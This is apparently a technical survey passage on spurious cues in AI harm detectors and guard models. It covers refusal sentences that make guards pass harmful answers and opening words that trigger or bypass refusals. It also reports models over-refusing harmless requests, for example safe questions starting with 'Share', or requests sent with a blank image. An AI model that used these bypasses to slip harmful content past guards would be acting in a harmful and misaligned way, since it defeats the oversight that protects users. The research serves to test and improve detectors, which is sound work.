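*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop. Its probes detected malicious intent with an AUROC of 1.0, but this fell below 0.10 on several language models when the researchers removed the most predictive words. They conclude that the probes relied on "surface-level artifacts rather than genuine semantic reasoning".

An AUROC below 0.10 means that something in the edited prompts still separated the classes very well, but the probe ranked them the wrong way round. Reversing every score would turn an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90. A probe that couldn't tell the classes apart would have an AUROC near 0.5.

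A classifier that only counted keywords wouldn't show this reversal. With the keywords removed, it would have nothing to count, so its AUROC would be close to 0.5. The paper's abstract doesn't explain the reversal, so what follows is conjecture.

The missing words may have been hiding an opposite effect in the rest of the prompt. Suppose they add 5 to a malicious prompt's sum, the rest of the prompt contributes −3, and a typical benign prompt has a sum of −1. Removing the words lowers the malicious prompt's sum from 2, above the benign one, to −3, below it. The editing itself could also be responsible. Malicious prompts presumably lost more words than benign ones, and the probe may give very low scores to the fragments that remain. In that case the experiment would partly measure the damage done to the text.

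The drop is also unusually large. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* ran a comparable test on probes for other behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Filtering out the text that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, compared with more than 90 in *The Illusion of Intent*. It is reasonable to accept that the harm probes used the removed words, but the size of their drop is a poor guide to how much they used them.

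A second test in *The Illusion of Intent* leaves the prompts intact and compares malicious and benign ones that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes did poorly on these as well. The proposed remedy, Contrastive Intent Probing, applies the matched-pair idea to vocabulary by training the probe on such pairs, so that the shared words can't predict the label. The researchers say this substantially improved robustness on same-vocabulary pairs, but they describe the test as a preliminary pilot study, and the abstract gives no figures. If the probe was trained and tested on the same kind of pair, the result also wouldn't show whether it had learned intent in general.

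### Refusals that make harmful answers look safe

Guard models that read the main model's answers can learn to use refusal as a cue. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two training datasets for such guards. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of them are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

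Developers often build training data for harm classifiers by collecting safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it, which comply. As a result, hardly any response in the data both refuses and causes harm, so a classifier can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. This cue is spurious because an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions is as harmful as the instructions alone.

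Feng and colleagues inserted a short, conventional refusal sentence into harmful responses and changed nothing else. As a control, they inserted sentences that were not refusals, such as an irrelevant fact. The table shows the share of all 282 harmful responses in the test for which at least one of three sentences, inserted at the start, changed the verdict from "harmful" to "unharmful".

| Guard model | Training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control sentence |
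|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The figure for WildGuard-7B understates the effect of the refusals, because that guard caught only 67% of the harmful responses even without them. The refusals made it miss more than half of the responses it would otherwise have caught. On a second test set, refusals at the end of the response flipped 59% of all verdicts on harmful responses.

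The control sentences make this stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because they show that inserting an arbitrary sentence has little effect on WildGuard. The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. A fragment containing no refusal flipped no verdicts, the beginning of a refusal flipped 5%, the full sentence flipped 21%, and the full sentence with an apology flipped 38%.

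Some of these guards also give a separate verdict on whether a response is a refusal. When an inserted sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal verdict from "complied" to "refused" in 62% of cases, compared with only 19% for Qwen3Guard-8B. So the harm verdict often changed even though the refusal verdict did not.

Refusals affected the two guards trained on Aegis2 data barely more than the control sentences did. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which explain the danger, offer other help or redirect the conversation instead of simply refusing. Refusal wording therefore covers a smaller part of the safe class, so it is a less useful cue for a guard to learn. This could explain the result, but the guards also differ in other ways, including their size and underlying language model. Training the same model with and without the added responses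 would be a cleaner test. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't disclosed the training data, fell in between, with 6% to 18% of verdicts flipped.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the effect without retraining the guard. They collected 300 cases where an inserted refusal had flipped the verdict, then learned an on–off switch for each attention head and neuron. The switches divided the guard into two parts, one chosen to reproduce its normal verdicts and the other to reproduce its mistakes. They then permanently disabled the second part, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

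Across seven guards, the average share of flipped verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards were also robust to refusals in the middle and at the end of a response, although the method had used only refusals at the start. Average F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful responses caught, fell by 0.3 points, and Feng and colleagues describe normal performance as broadly preserved.

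The published F1 and detection figures, together with the size of the test set, imply that false positives on harmless responses also increased in all seven guards. The average false positive rate rose from about 3.7% to 5.8%, and the rate for the smaller Llama Guard 3 more than doubled, from 5.6% to 11.9%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from guards labeling more responses harmful in general.

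### Refusals triggered by an opening word

*Safety Mirage*, by Chen and colleagues, finds a similar association in VLGuard, a dataset of images and questions for teaching vision-language models to refuse unsafe requests. More than 80% of the dataset's safe questions begin with "what", and only unsafe questions begin with "share".

Chen and colleagues reworded safe questions to begin with "Share" and gave them to a LLaVA-1.5-7B model fine-tuned on VLGuard. The refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 91.8%. The original LLaVA refused 0.4% of the questions in either form, so the new wording did not prompt refusals by itself. Masking the word "Share" in the fine-tuned model's input made a refusal less likely.

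Starting a question with "What" had the opposite effect. Against the fine-tuned model, rewording unsafe questions to start with "What" and allowing three attempts at each raised the share that got a harmful answer from 0.2% to 55%. Extra attempts also raised the share for the original model, from 64% to 90%, but paraphrases without "What" remained ineffective against the fine-tuned model.

The effect of the word "what" depends on the training data. In SPA-VL, another dataset, many of the questions where training favours a refusal begin with "what". A model trained on it refused 39% of safe questions as written and about 79% when they began with "What". The same word made the other model more compliant, in line with its training data.

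VLGuard's safe and unsafe questions both come with images, so image presence could not distinguish them. Adding noise to the images, blurring them or changing their colours altered the refusal rate after "Share" by less than one percentage point. The text caused the error in this model. This result is not evidence against an image cue in a detector trained on data where only one class has images.

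As a remedy, Chen and colleagues tried machine unlearning, which aims to remove harmful knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. One version pushes the model's internal vectors for unsafe material towards a random vector. A model trained this way refused only 7.6% of the safe questions that began with "Share" and gave harmful answers to 10% of the unsafe ones that began with "What". It rarely refused unsafe questions, and instead gave irrelevant responses to 94% of them. Chen and colleagues call the approach label-free, but someone still has to decide which questions are unsafe, so an association between wording and harm remains in the data.

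These refusal rates can't serve as a harm detector's false positive rates. A detector produces a harm score, and its developer can move the threshold, whereas a model's refusals also depend on whether it can read the picture and how helpful its training has made it. Training a model to refuse is still similar to training a detector. VLGuard's refusals begin with phrases such as "I'm sorry", so choosing the first words of an answer is close to choosing between two labels.

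A detector attached to such a model may or may not make the same mistake, depending on its design. A guard model with its own training data might be unaffected. A probe on the model's hidden states could learn to disregard "Share" if harmful and benign training prompts both began with it. HiddenDetect has no such training step and scores prompts by signs of refusal, so it would probably give a harmless request beginning with "Share" a high score.

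## How to test which feature a detector uses

A test for either cue, image presence or answer format, has to hold the other fixed. A crossed test can test for both cues by using all eight combinations of three properties: harmful or benign, image or no image, and multiple choice or free text.

### Running a crossed test

The developer starts with harmful and benign requests that are complete as text, such as "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" A question like "Where is this?" won't work, because it means nothing without its photo. Each request then goes through five steps:

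1. Write a free-text version and a multiple-choice version on the same subject.
2. Copy both versions and attach an image to the copies, without changing a word of the text.
3. Ask people who can't see the detector's scores to label all four versions as harmful or benign, and drop the request if an edit changed the label.
4. Run the four versions through the detector, and record each score and whether it led to a flag. A refusal by the whole system is not a substitute for a flag.
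5. Compare the flag rates of groups that differ in only one property.

Step 3 needs a written definition of harm that settles the hard case of dangerous questions with one-letter answers.

The image effect is the flag rate with an image minus the flag rate without one, at the same harmfulness and format. The eight groups give four image effects. The format effect is the multiple-choice flag rate minus the free-text flag rate, at the same harmfulness and image presence.

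These are invented results for one detector:

| Share flagged | Free text, no image | Free text, image | Multiple choice, no image | Multiple choice, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2% | 31% | 0% | 2% |
| Harmful | 98% | 100% | 69% | 98% |

For benign free-text requests, the image effect is 29 percentage points. These requests are harmless with or without an image, so the detector must be using image presence or some property of the images in the test. But the effect is only 2 points each for benign quizzes and harmful free-text requests. A developer who tested only those two groups would conclude that the detector almost ignores images.

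In this example, the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the detector flags anything above 0. Without an image, benign free-text requests average −2 and harmful ones average 2. An image adds 1.5 to every score, and the multiple-choice format subtracts 1.5. Adding 1.5 changes many verdicts in a group that averages slightly below the threshold, but very few in a group far from it. Step 4 therefore records scores as well as flags.

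For harmful requests without an image, the quiz format lowers detection by 29 points, so the detector misses nearly a third of harmful quiz questions. Attaching an image brings detection back to 98%, but only because the two spurious cues, image presence and quiz format, cancel out.

A test can miss a cue if its benign requests are all far from the detector's threshold. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless requests and measured how often the models themselves refused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of neutral requests with or without the image, but the image raised its refusal rate on harmless requests about sensitive topics from 12% to 63%. Their first sample of sensitive requests came from the top of a file sorted by category, so it covered only two of the benchmark's ten topics. They repeated the test with 30 requests from each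 topic.

Because every request appears both with and without the image, the developer can compare each one with itself. McNemar's exact test counts only the requests whose verdict changed. If the edit makes no difference, a change is equally likely in either direction, like a coin toss. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, 33 verdicts changed in one direction and one in the other. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven with probability

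2 × (1 + 34) / 2³⁴ ≈ 0.000000004

In another comparison, eight verdicts changed in each direction, which is no evidence of an effect. Both versions were also collected in the same batch, because the tested models can answer the same prompt differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A guard model on a remote server could vary in the same way.

### Choosing the images and instructions

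If a developer attaches the same blank image to every request, the image adds no harmful content and no information about any particular request. A change in the flag rate must then come from the presence of an attachment or from a property of that file.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, refusals varied with the colour and pixel count of the blank image. Few users send blank images, so a detector might also react to one because it is unusual. This seems especially likely for an anomaly detector.

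An image also makes the input longer, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether length explained their results. They padded the text with a neutral sentence, repeated until it took up about as many tokens as the image. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the harmless requests without padding, at most 54% with padding, and 86% with the largest blank image, so length doesn't explain the effect in that model.

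An unrelated picture, such as a drawing or a beach photo, tests whether the detector reacts to images in general or only to blank ones. However, the detector may also react to the picture's content or to its mismatch with the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 11% of sensitive but harmless requests as plain text, 34% with a blank image and 63% with a line drawing. Li and colleagues also got different results from blank squares, noise and photos in their eight-condition study. A developer should therefore use several images of each kind and report how much the image effect varies between them.

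To isolate the effect of the requested answer format, the developer can keep the question and its four options and change only the final instruction, from "Answer with one letter" to "Explain your answer in a paragraph". This holds the subject and layout fixed. But the two instructions also differ in wording and length, and changing the instruction can change which token a probe reads.

A placebo helps measure these side effects. "Answer with one letter" and "Give only the letter" request the same output, so any difference in results comes from wording. A test that adds an instruction also needs a placebo. When Zhang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no image attached, to respond to the text of the request, its refusals rose by 10 points. A developer who compared a plain question with one that ended "Answer with one letter" could mistake an effect like this for a format cue.

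The opposite edit removes the harm and keeps everything else. Wang and colleagues' cleaned prompts did this for wording, and *Omni-UBench* (2026) does it for several types of input by replacing the harmful material with meaningless content. One guard, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, still flagged 100% of the masked text inputs and 99% of the masked inputs that combined text and an image. It was clearly responding to something other than the harm. Because the two rates are nearly equal, there is no sign that the images caused the flags. The filler is also an artefact, and a guard could flag it even if it would never meet such content in ordinary use.

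### Leaving out a whole dataset

A crossed test can only check cues that the developer has thought of. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can reveal a problem even when the developer doesn't suspect a particular cue. The developer trains the detector on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. A random split puts examples from every dataset in both training and testing, so a detector can score well by recognizing each prompt's source.

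In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin compared the two methods on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails and attempts to extract a password. The benign ones included general instructions and emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin merged two of the password datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

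Across four language models, AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower when whole datasets were held out than when the data was split randomly. Six datasets came with their own test sets, so the comparison can be made for each one. The table gives accuracy for probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Other examples from it in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
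| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. All the Enron emails are benign, so any that the probe flags are false positives. Their false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The rate was only 0.4% on Dolly, another benign dataset that the probe had not seen. A developer who held out only Dolly would have missed the high false positive rate on emails.

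Part of the drop may come from thresholds rather than worse detection. The accuracy figures use a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. The held-out AUROC also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If some probes score everything higher than others, the pooled ranking is worse even when each probe ranks its own inputs well.

To find features specific to a dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Suppose a feature has weight w in a probe trained on all the datasets, and weight w₋ᵢ in a probe trained without dataset i. Its retention is

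retention = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all datasets i

A feature whose weight falls from 10 to 0.3 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 3%, so its usefulness to the probe depends almost entirely on that dataset. Fomin's examples of features that identify a dataset are email formatting, for Enron, and code patterns, for certain prompt-injection datasets.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 50%. Six of those 14 would be hard to spot by other means because they were noticeably more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack. The number of features below the cut-off rises from 7 to 28 as the cut-off moves from 30% to 70%.

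Removing all 14 features lowered the average AUROC on datasets with both classes only from 0.867 to 0.866, so they can't account for the drop in performance. Fomin suggests that other features compensate, which is plausible because a separate classifier could identify the source dataset from the full list of features with 96.6% accuracy.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can fail to reveal that a detector relies on image presence. If every harmful dataset has images and no benign one does, leaving out any single dataset doesn't remove the cue, so the detector can still get a near-perfect score by flagging every input with an image.

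Fomin's results include a milder example of training on one dataset raising accuracy on another. AdvBench and HarmBench both list direct harmful requests, and their hidden states are similar. Accuracy on the two was 71% when Fomin held them out of training one at a time, but 45% when both were held out together. A developer who suspects a shared cue therefore has to hold out every dataset that has it, or run a crossed test.

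### Counterfactual modality attribution

The tests above measure behaviour across many inputs. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counterfactual modality attribution, which estimates how much the image and the text each contributed to a single verdict. The method searches for nearby edits to the image and text that change the verdict, using generative models to keep the edits realistic. It then scores all four combinations of the original or edited image with the original or edited text.

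Suppose a detector flags a photo with a question. These invented scores are log-odds of harm:

| | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Edited image | −2.0 | −2.2 |

Starting from the fully edited input, the method restores one part at a time:

image contribution = 1.8 − (−2.2) = 4.0

text contribution = −2.0 − (−2.2) = 0.2

interaction = 2.0 − 1.8 − (−2.0) + (−2.2) = 0

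The three contributions add up to 4.2, the total difference between the original and edited inputs, and the image accounts for nearly all of it. The method then compares these contributions with those of a reference set and picks out unusual cases for a person to review.

Hasić and colleagues tested it on classifiers they had deliberately trained to use a cue. The classifiers were small networks that took Gemma-3-4B's final-token representation as input, much as a probe does. In a dataset of handwritten digits with accompanying text, a small mark in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2% of inputs. In another version, a line of text revealed the label in 2% of inputs. In a collection of 2,182 radiology studies, a hospital marker on the scan indicated an abnormal result in 6% of studies.

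The method distinguished predictions that followed a cue from predictions without one, with an AUROC of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the scans. It also located the planted image marks accurately. The area shared by the edit and the mark, divided by their combined area, was 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the scans. InterSHAP, an existing method, detected the cues almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 1.000, but doesn't locate them. The tests were small, with at most 15 inputs in each digit group and 10 in each scan group.

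These results may not carry over to a harm detector that has learned image presence. The planted cues were rare, so a prediction that relied on one looked unusual. If half of a detector's inputs have images and it relies on image presence in all of them, such predictions are normal for the detector and may not look unusual. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may remain undetected.

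Testing image presence this way has a more basic problem, because the edited image is still an image and all four scores include whatever image presence adds. If it adds 3 to every score, the 3 cancels in each subtraction. The method could therefore give image presence a contribution of zero even when it causes every false positive. Removing the image instead of editing it would fix this, if the detector accepts plain text.

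A corner mark is irrelevant by design, but a detector can be right to rely heavily on the image, as with a photo of a weapon. The reviewer still has to judge whether the edit removed a spurious cue or the harm itself. Generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU, so the method suits occasional audits better than live traffic.

### How averages hide the failure

How well an overall false positive rate hides an image cue depends on the share of inputs with images. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of benign text inputs and 20% of benign inputs with images. If 2% of a benign test set has images, the overall rate is

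0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.5%

If 30% of benign traffic has images after launch, the same detector gives

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 20% ≈ 6.1%

The rate is twelve times as high. Images already accounted for 80% of the false positives in the test set, but only 2% of its inputs. Sorting the flagged inputs by type would have shown this.

A test set of 1,000 benign inputs would contain only 20 images, too few to measure precisely how often the detector flags benign images. If it flagged four of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. With 500 images and 100 flags, the range narrows to about 17% to 24%. Once the developer knows the rate for each type of input, they can use the calculation above to find the overall rate for any mix of traffic.

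The 0.5% in this example is close to a figure from a real system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points compared with the same model without them, or about 19 more refusals. This is good evidence that the classifiers added few refusals on average, but it doesn't show how the extra refusals were split between text and photos.

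Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable than average for one group, chemistry-related queries. This is unsurprising because the classifiers were trained to block help with chemical weapons.

The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of production queries between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. This is not directly comparable with the earlier system's figure, which is an increase over an unguarded model. The new design also explains less of the fall than the two figures suggest, because a system of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic when Cunningham and colleagues evaluated it for the same paper.

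A final refusal rate also doesn't show which inputs the earlier stages of a cascade flag. The first-stage probe in the later system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If 5% of all traffic contained images and the probe flagged all of it, images would account for about 90% of what the second stage checked. The second stage could still clear them and keep the final refusal rate at 0.05%. A developer therefore needs false positive rates for each input type at each stage.

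The choice of benign images also matters. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports guards' results on 428 harmless image–text pairs, chosen because the image or the text could look unsafe on its own. The best guard flagged 42.5% of them, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78.3%. These rates are weak evidence of how often the guards flag ordinary photos, and they don't show how much image presence contributed, because every pair had an image. A useful breakdown would report ordinary and alarming-looking photos separately, and compare the results for each with those for the same requests as plain text.

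Detection rates need the same breakdown. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a safety figure can't be interpreted without the corresponding figure for benign inputs, because a defence that refuses everything also stops every attack. A detector that catches 99% of harmful inputs with images may recognize harm well, or it may flag 99% of all inputs with images, harmful or not.

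## How training sets cause the failure and how they can prevent it

The most direct way to show that a training set causes the failure would be to train the same harm detector several times, changing only the harmful prompts in the training set, and test each version on the same harmless photos and quizzes. No published study appears to have done this for image presence or multiple-choice format. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) trains the same starting models on five safety datasets and measures how often the trained models refuse harmless requests, but it doesn't test a separate harm detector.

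### Comparisons that come close

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained two versions of a detector, a logistic regression on the outputs of a few attention heads at the last prompt token. They trained one on MM-SafetyBench, a set of attacks that mostly use images, with harmless counterparts from another paper. They trained the other on VLGuard. As a check, they also trained classifiers on LLaVA's image encoder alone, which doesn't receive the question.

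| Features used | Accuracy on MM-SafetyBench | Accuracy on VLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder only (best 16 heads) | 94.0% | 50.0% |
| Language model, last prompt token | 95.4% | 98.4% |

In this version of MM-SafetyBench, malicious and benign prompts differ only in their images, so the image alone nearly determines the label. A classifier could be using the images' content or only their visual appearance. It can't be using the presence of an image, because both classes have images.

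The 50.0% on VLGuard is what guessing would give, and the dataset's design explains why. According to *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024), the VLGuard test set has 558 safe images, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction. Zheng and colleagues' published rates for undefended models all correspond to whole numbers out of 558, in both classes, so their test seems to have paired each of these images with both a harmless and a harmful instruction. A classifier that uses only the image gives both instructions the same verdict, so it gets exactly one of them right.

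The detector trained on MM-SafetyBench was 88.6% accurate on VLGuard without further training. If that test used the same pairs, a detector that had learned only about pictures would have scored 50%. This one evidently responded to harmful text as well, although its training set hardly required it to. A detector can therefore be trained on data with an easy cue and not rely on that cue entirely.

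A second comparison, on a different task, changes only the training data. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on six open models to find instructions that attackers had planted in tool outputs. On the standard evaluation, position in the conversation and text lengths gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any hidden states. Ordinary probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection, and 92% to 98% of harmless passages formatted to look like injections.

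Kale and Vishwanath then added harmless cases of both kinds to the training data. At the same default threshold, the false positive rates fell to 4–27% and 3–16% in applications the probes had seen in training. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, up from 91%. In new applications, false positives stayed low, but detection depended on the model and on how the developer set the threshold.

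That is strong evidence that training data can both cause a spurious cue and remove most of it. It does not show how large the effect is for photos or quizzes.

### What common datasets contain

The datasets a developer combines determine whether a harm detector can learn image presence. The table describes eight that often appear in this research. It draws on Zheng and colleagues, *SafeSteer* (2026), *MLLM-Protector* (Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024), and papers from the earlier sections. Descriptions of these datasets seldom mention the answer format, so the formats in the last column are inferred from the kind of request, except for MMMU's, which AutoSteer's developers describe.

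| Dataset | Label | Image attached | Answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | Harmful | Always; the harm is in the text | Free text |
| VLGuard | Both | Always | Free text |
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful | In three of its four versions | Free text |
| FigStep | Harmful | Always; the image contains the harmful text | Free text |
| JailBreakV | Harmful | Always | Free text |
| Alpaca | Benign | Never | Free text |
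| MM-Vet | Benign | Always | Mostly free text |
| MMMU | Benign | Always | Mostly a letter or a few characters |

A crossed test has eight groups, and these datasets fill five. Among requests without an image, the only benign ones come from Alpaca and the only harmful ones from the text-only version of MM-SafetyBench. MMMU supplies benign quizzes with images, and an exam set such as MMLU could supply benign quizzes without images. But no dataset in the table has harmful quizzes, so a detector trained on any mixture of these eight datasets can't learn from them that a multiple-choice question may be harmful.

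*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) includes multiple-choice versions of questions that are dangerous in combination with their images. These only partly fill the gap, because each question offers one safe reply and three bad ones, and a user who asks which of four replies is right isn't obviously making a harmful request. The options also average 770 characters, so they don't look much like typical quiz options.

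Changing only the harmful set can reverse the meaning of an image. Take a benign class that is half Alpaca and half MM-Vet, so that half of it has images:

| Harmful class | Harmful examples with an image | Benign examples with an image | What an image suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | 100% | 50% | Harm |
| MM-SafetyBench, text-only version | 0% | 50% | Safety |
| Half of each | 50% | 50% | Nothing |

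When the harmful training examples come from VLSafe, an image doubles the odds that an example is harmful, and every text-only example is benign. A detector that learned this pattern would tend to flag holiday photos and let dangerous text through. If the harmful examples came from text-only MM-SafetyBench instead, the detector would tend to flag harmless text and miss dangerous images. The benign examples and the detector's design are the same in both cases.

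A test set can hide the cue in the same way. A detector trained on VLSafe and Alpaca could get a perfect score on FigStep and Alpaca just by checking for an image. The same detector would flag every benign input if MM-Vet replaced Alpaca, and would miss every harmful input if text-only MM-SafetyBench replaced FigStep. Either swap would expose the problem, but adding JailBreakV to the harmful inputs would not.

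Pairing harmful examples from VLSafe with benign ones from MMMU puts an image in every input, so the detector can't separate the classes by image presence. But only the benign prompts ask for the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so the detector can learn to use that format as a sign of safety instead of judging harmfulness.

Even in a collection of many datasets, where the imbalance is less obvious, a detector can still predict the label from the source. Of the 13 datasets that David and Fomin used to evaluate probes, five contain only malicious prompts and four only benign ones. These nine supply about two thirds of the roughly 19,500 prompts. A detector that identified each prompt's source and guessed that source's more common label would be right about 87% of the time. David and Fomin guard against this by leaving each dataset out of training when they test on it.

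The labels for a whole source can also be doubtful. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) trains a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that developers add to a model's input, on 227 jailbreaks from JailBreakV and 1,000 "harmless" examples from VLSafe. Image presence doesn't predict the label because both sources have images, but the source predicts it perfectly. However, Zheng and colleagues describe VLSafe as containing only malicious prompts. If *The Safety Reminder* used those prompts unchanged, its benign class consists of harmful requests.

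### Two training mixes

MLLM-Protector is an early example of a harm detector whose training data tied labels to sources. Pi and colleagues trained it on about 370,000 examples. Around 300,000 came from SafeRLHF, a text dataset with safe and harmful answers to malicious questions. ChatGPT wrote another 20,000 question–answer pairs. The remaining 50,000 were conversations about images, taken from LLaVA's training data. Pi and colleagues labelled every answer in them harmless so that the detector would not flag ordinary conversations.

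The aim was sensible, but the mix contains no harmful answers from LLaVA's data. The detector's only input is the main model's response, so it can't learn image presence directly. But it could learn to treat the style of LLaVA's answers, such as a calm description of a scene, as a sign of safety. It would then miss harmful answers in the same style rather than flag harmless photos.

The published accuracy doesn't suggest that the detector relied heavily on this cue. On held-out data that included image conversations, the 3-billion-parameter version caught 99.9% of harmful responses but passed only 84.9% of harmless ones. A detector that passed anything in LLaVA's style should have passed nearly all of the harmless responses. But these may also have included safe answers by ChatGPT, and the paper doesn't give separate rates for the two sources.

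A second cue, whether the answer refuses the request, is easier to spot. When Pi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate training data, they showed it sample answers for each topic, and every acceptable sample declines the request while every unacceptable one complies. Feng and colleagues found the same association between refusal and safety in newer guard datasets.

The same paper also contains a counterexample. Before building the detector, Pi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on about 60,000 images with malicious questions and harmless answers, and no benign questions. Attacks from MM-SafetyBench then succeeded slightly more often, rising from 61.1% to 63.6% for pictures of text and to 65.8% for illustrated versions, even though the training data could have taught the model to decline whenever it saw an image. General ability fell, with accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photos,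 dropping from 62.0% to 49.2%. Pi and colleagues blame forgetting. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a model doesn't always learn the cue that an empty group makes available.

Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, assembled a much broader mix for a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict:

| Input | Examples | Share | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
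| Text | 63,799 | 52% | WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails, ToxicChat |
| Image | 13,267 | 11% | UnsafeBench, BadNews, HOD and two sets of hateful memes |
| Text and image | 46,030 | 37% | SPA-VL |

They used half of the text data and half of SPA-VL to balance the three input types, and part of HOD to balance harmful and harmless images. This improves on a mix where only one class has images. But their statistics table counts examples by input type without giving the label counts within each type, which determine whether image presence is a cue.

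The test results don't settle the question. The 7-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 70.8% on images without text. If half of those images were harmful, a detector that flagged all of them would score 66.7%, with 50% precision and 100% recall. F1 can therefore be fairly high even when a detector flags every harmless image, so a false positive rate would be more informative.

The same test does show that Llama Guard 3 Vision doesn't treat an image as a sign of harm. Its F1 on these images was 0.48%, which means it flagged hardly any of the harmful ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on image–text pairs struggle with images alone.

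GuardReasoner-VL's training also includes a step that could introduce a new cue. Liu and colleagues join the texts and images of two randomly chosen examples and label the result harmful if either part is. When half of the originals are harmful, this makes

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of the joined examples harmful. A merged picture thus becomes evidence of harm, and a user who uploads a harmless collage might pay for it. Joined examples make up a fifth of the data for the reinforcement learning stage. Choosing the pairs so that half of the results are benign would remove the association while still teaching the guard to find harm among harmless material.

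### Filling and reweighting groups

If a group is empty, the developer has to find or write examples for it. For the holiday-photo detector, that means harmless requests with images and dangerous requests in plain text. Kale and Vishwanath's results are the best evidence that this works. Devbunova's retrained probe is weaker evidence that it also works for format, because dataset source may explain some of the probe's improvement.

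If a group is small but not empty, the developer can weight its examples more heavily. In the earlier example, two groups each made up 47.5% of the training set and the other two made up 2.5% each. If each example in the small groups gets a weight of 10 and each example in the large groups gets about 0.53, every group counts for a quarter of the total. The presence of an image then no longer predicts harm, so the best rule uses only content.

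Worst-group training sets the weights automatically. During training, the code measures the average loss in each group and raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. In the worked example, the high-loss groups would be benign inputs with images and harmful inputs without them.

These methods have a price. A common measure of how many examples a weighted set is worth is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 1,000 examples, it is

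1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190

The reweighted set is therefore equivalent to about 190 equally weighted examples. One mislabeled photo now does as much damage as ten would have before reweighting. Reweighting also can't help a group with no examples.

Reweighting can also lose its effect as training continues. Giving an example a weight of 10 has the same effect on the loss as including it ten times. But a linear probe can approach the max-margin boundary, which depends only on where the nearest examples lie, so duplicates don't move it. Reweighting matters more when training stops early or penalizes large model weights.

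Both methods require the developer to know which group each example belongs to. Groups are trivial to label for image presence and easy for answer format, but hard for a cue like "sounds like a textbook". The evidence for both methods comes mostly from standard classification benchmarks, and nobody appears to have tested them on a harm detector with an image cue.

### Matched pairs

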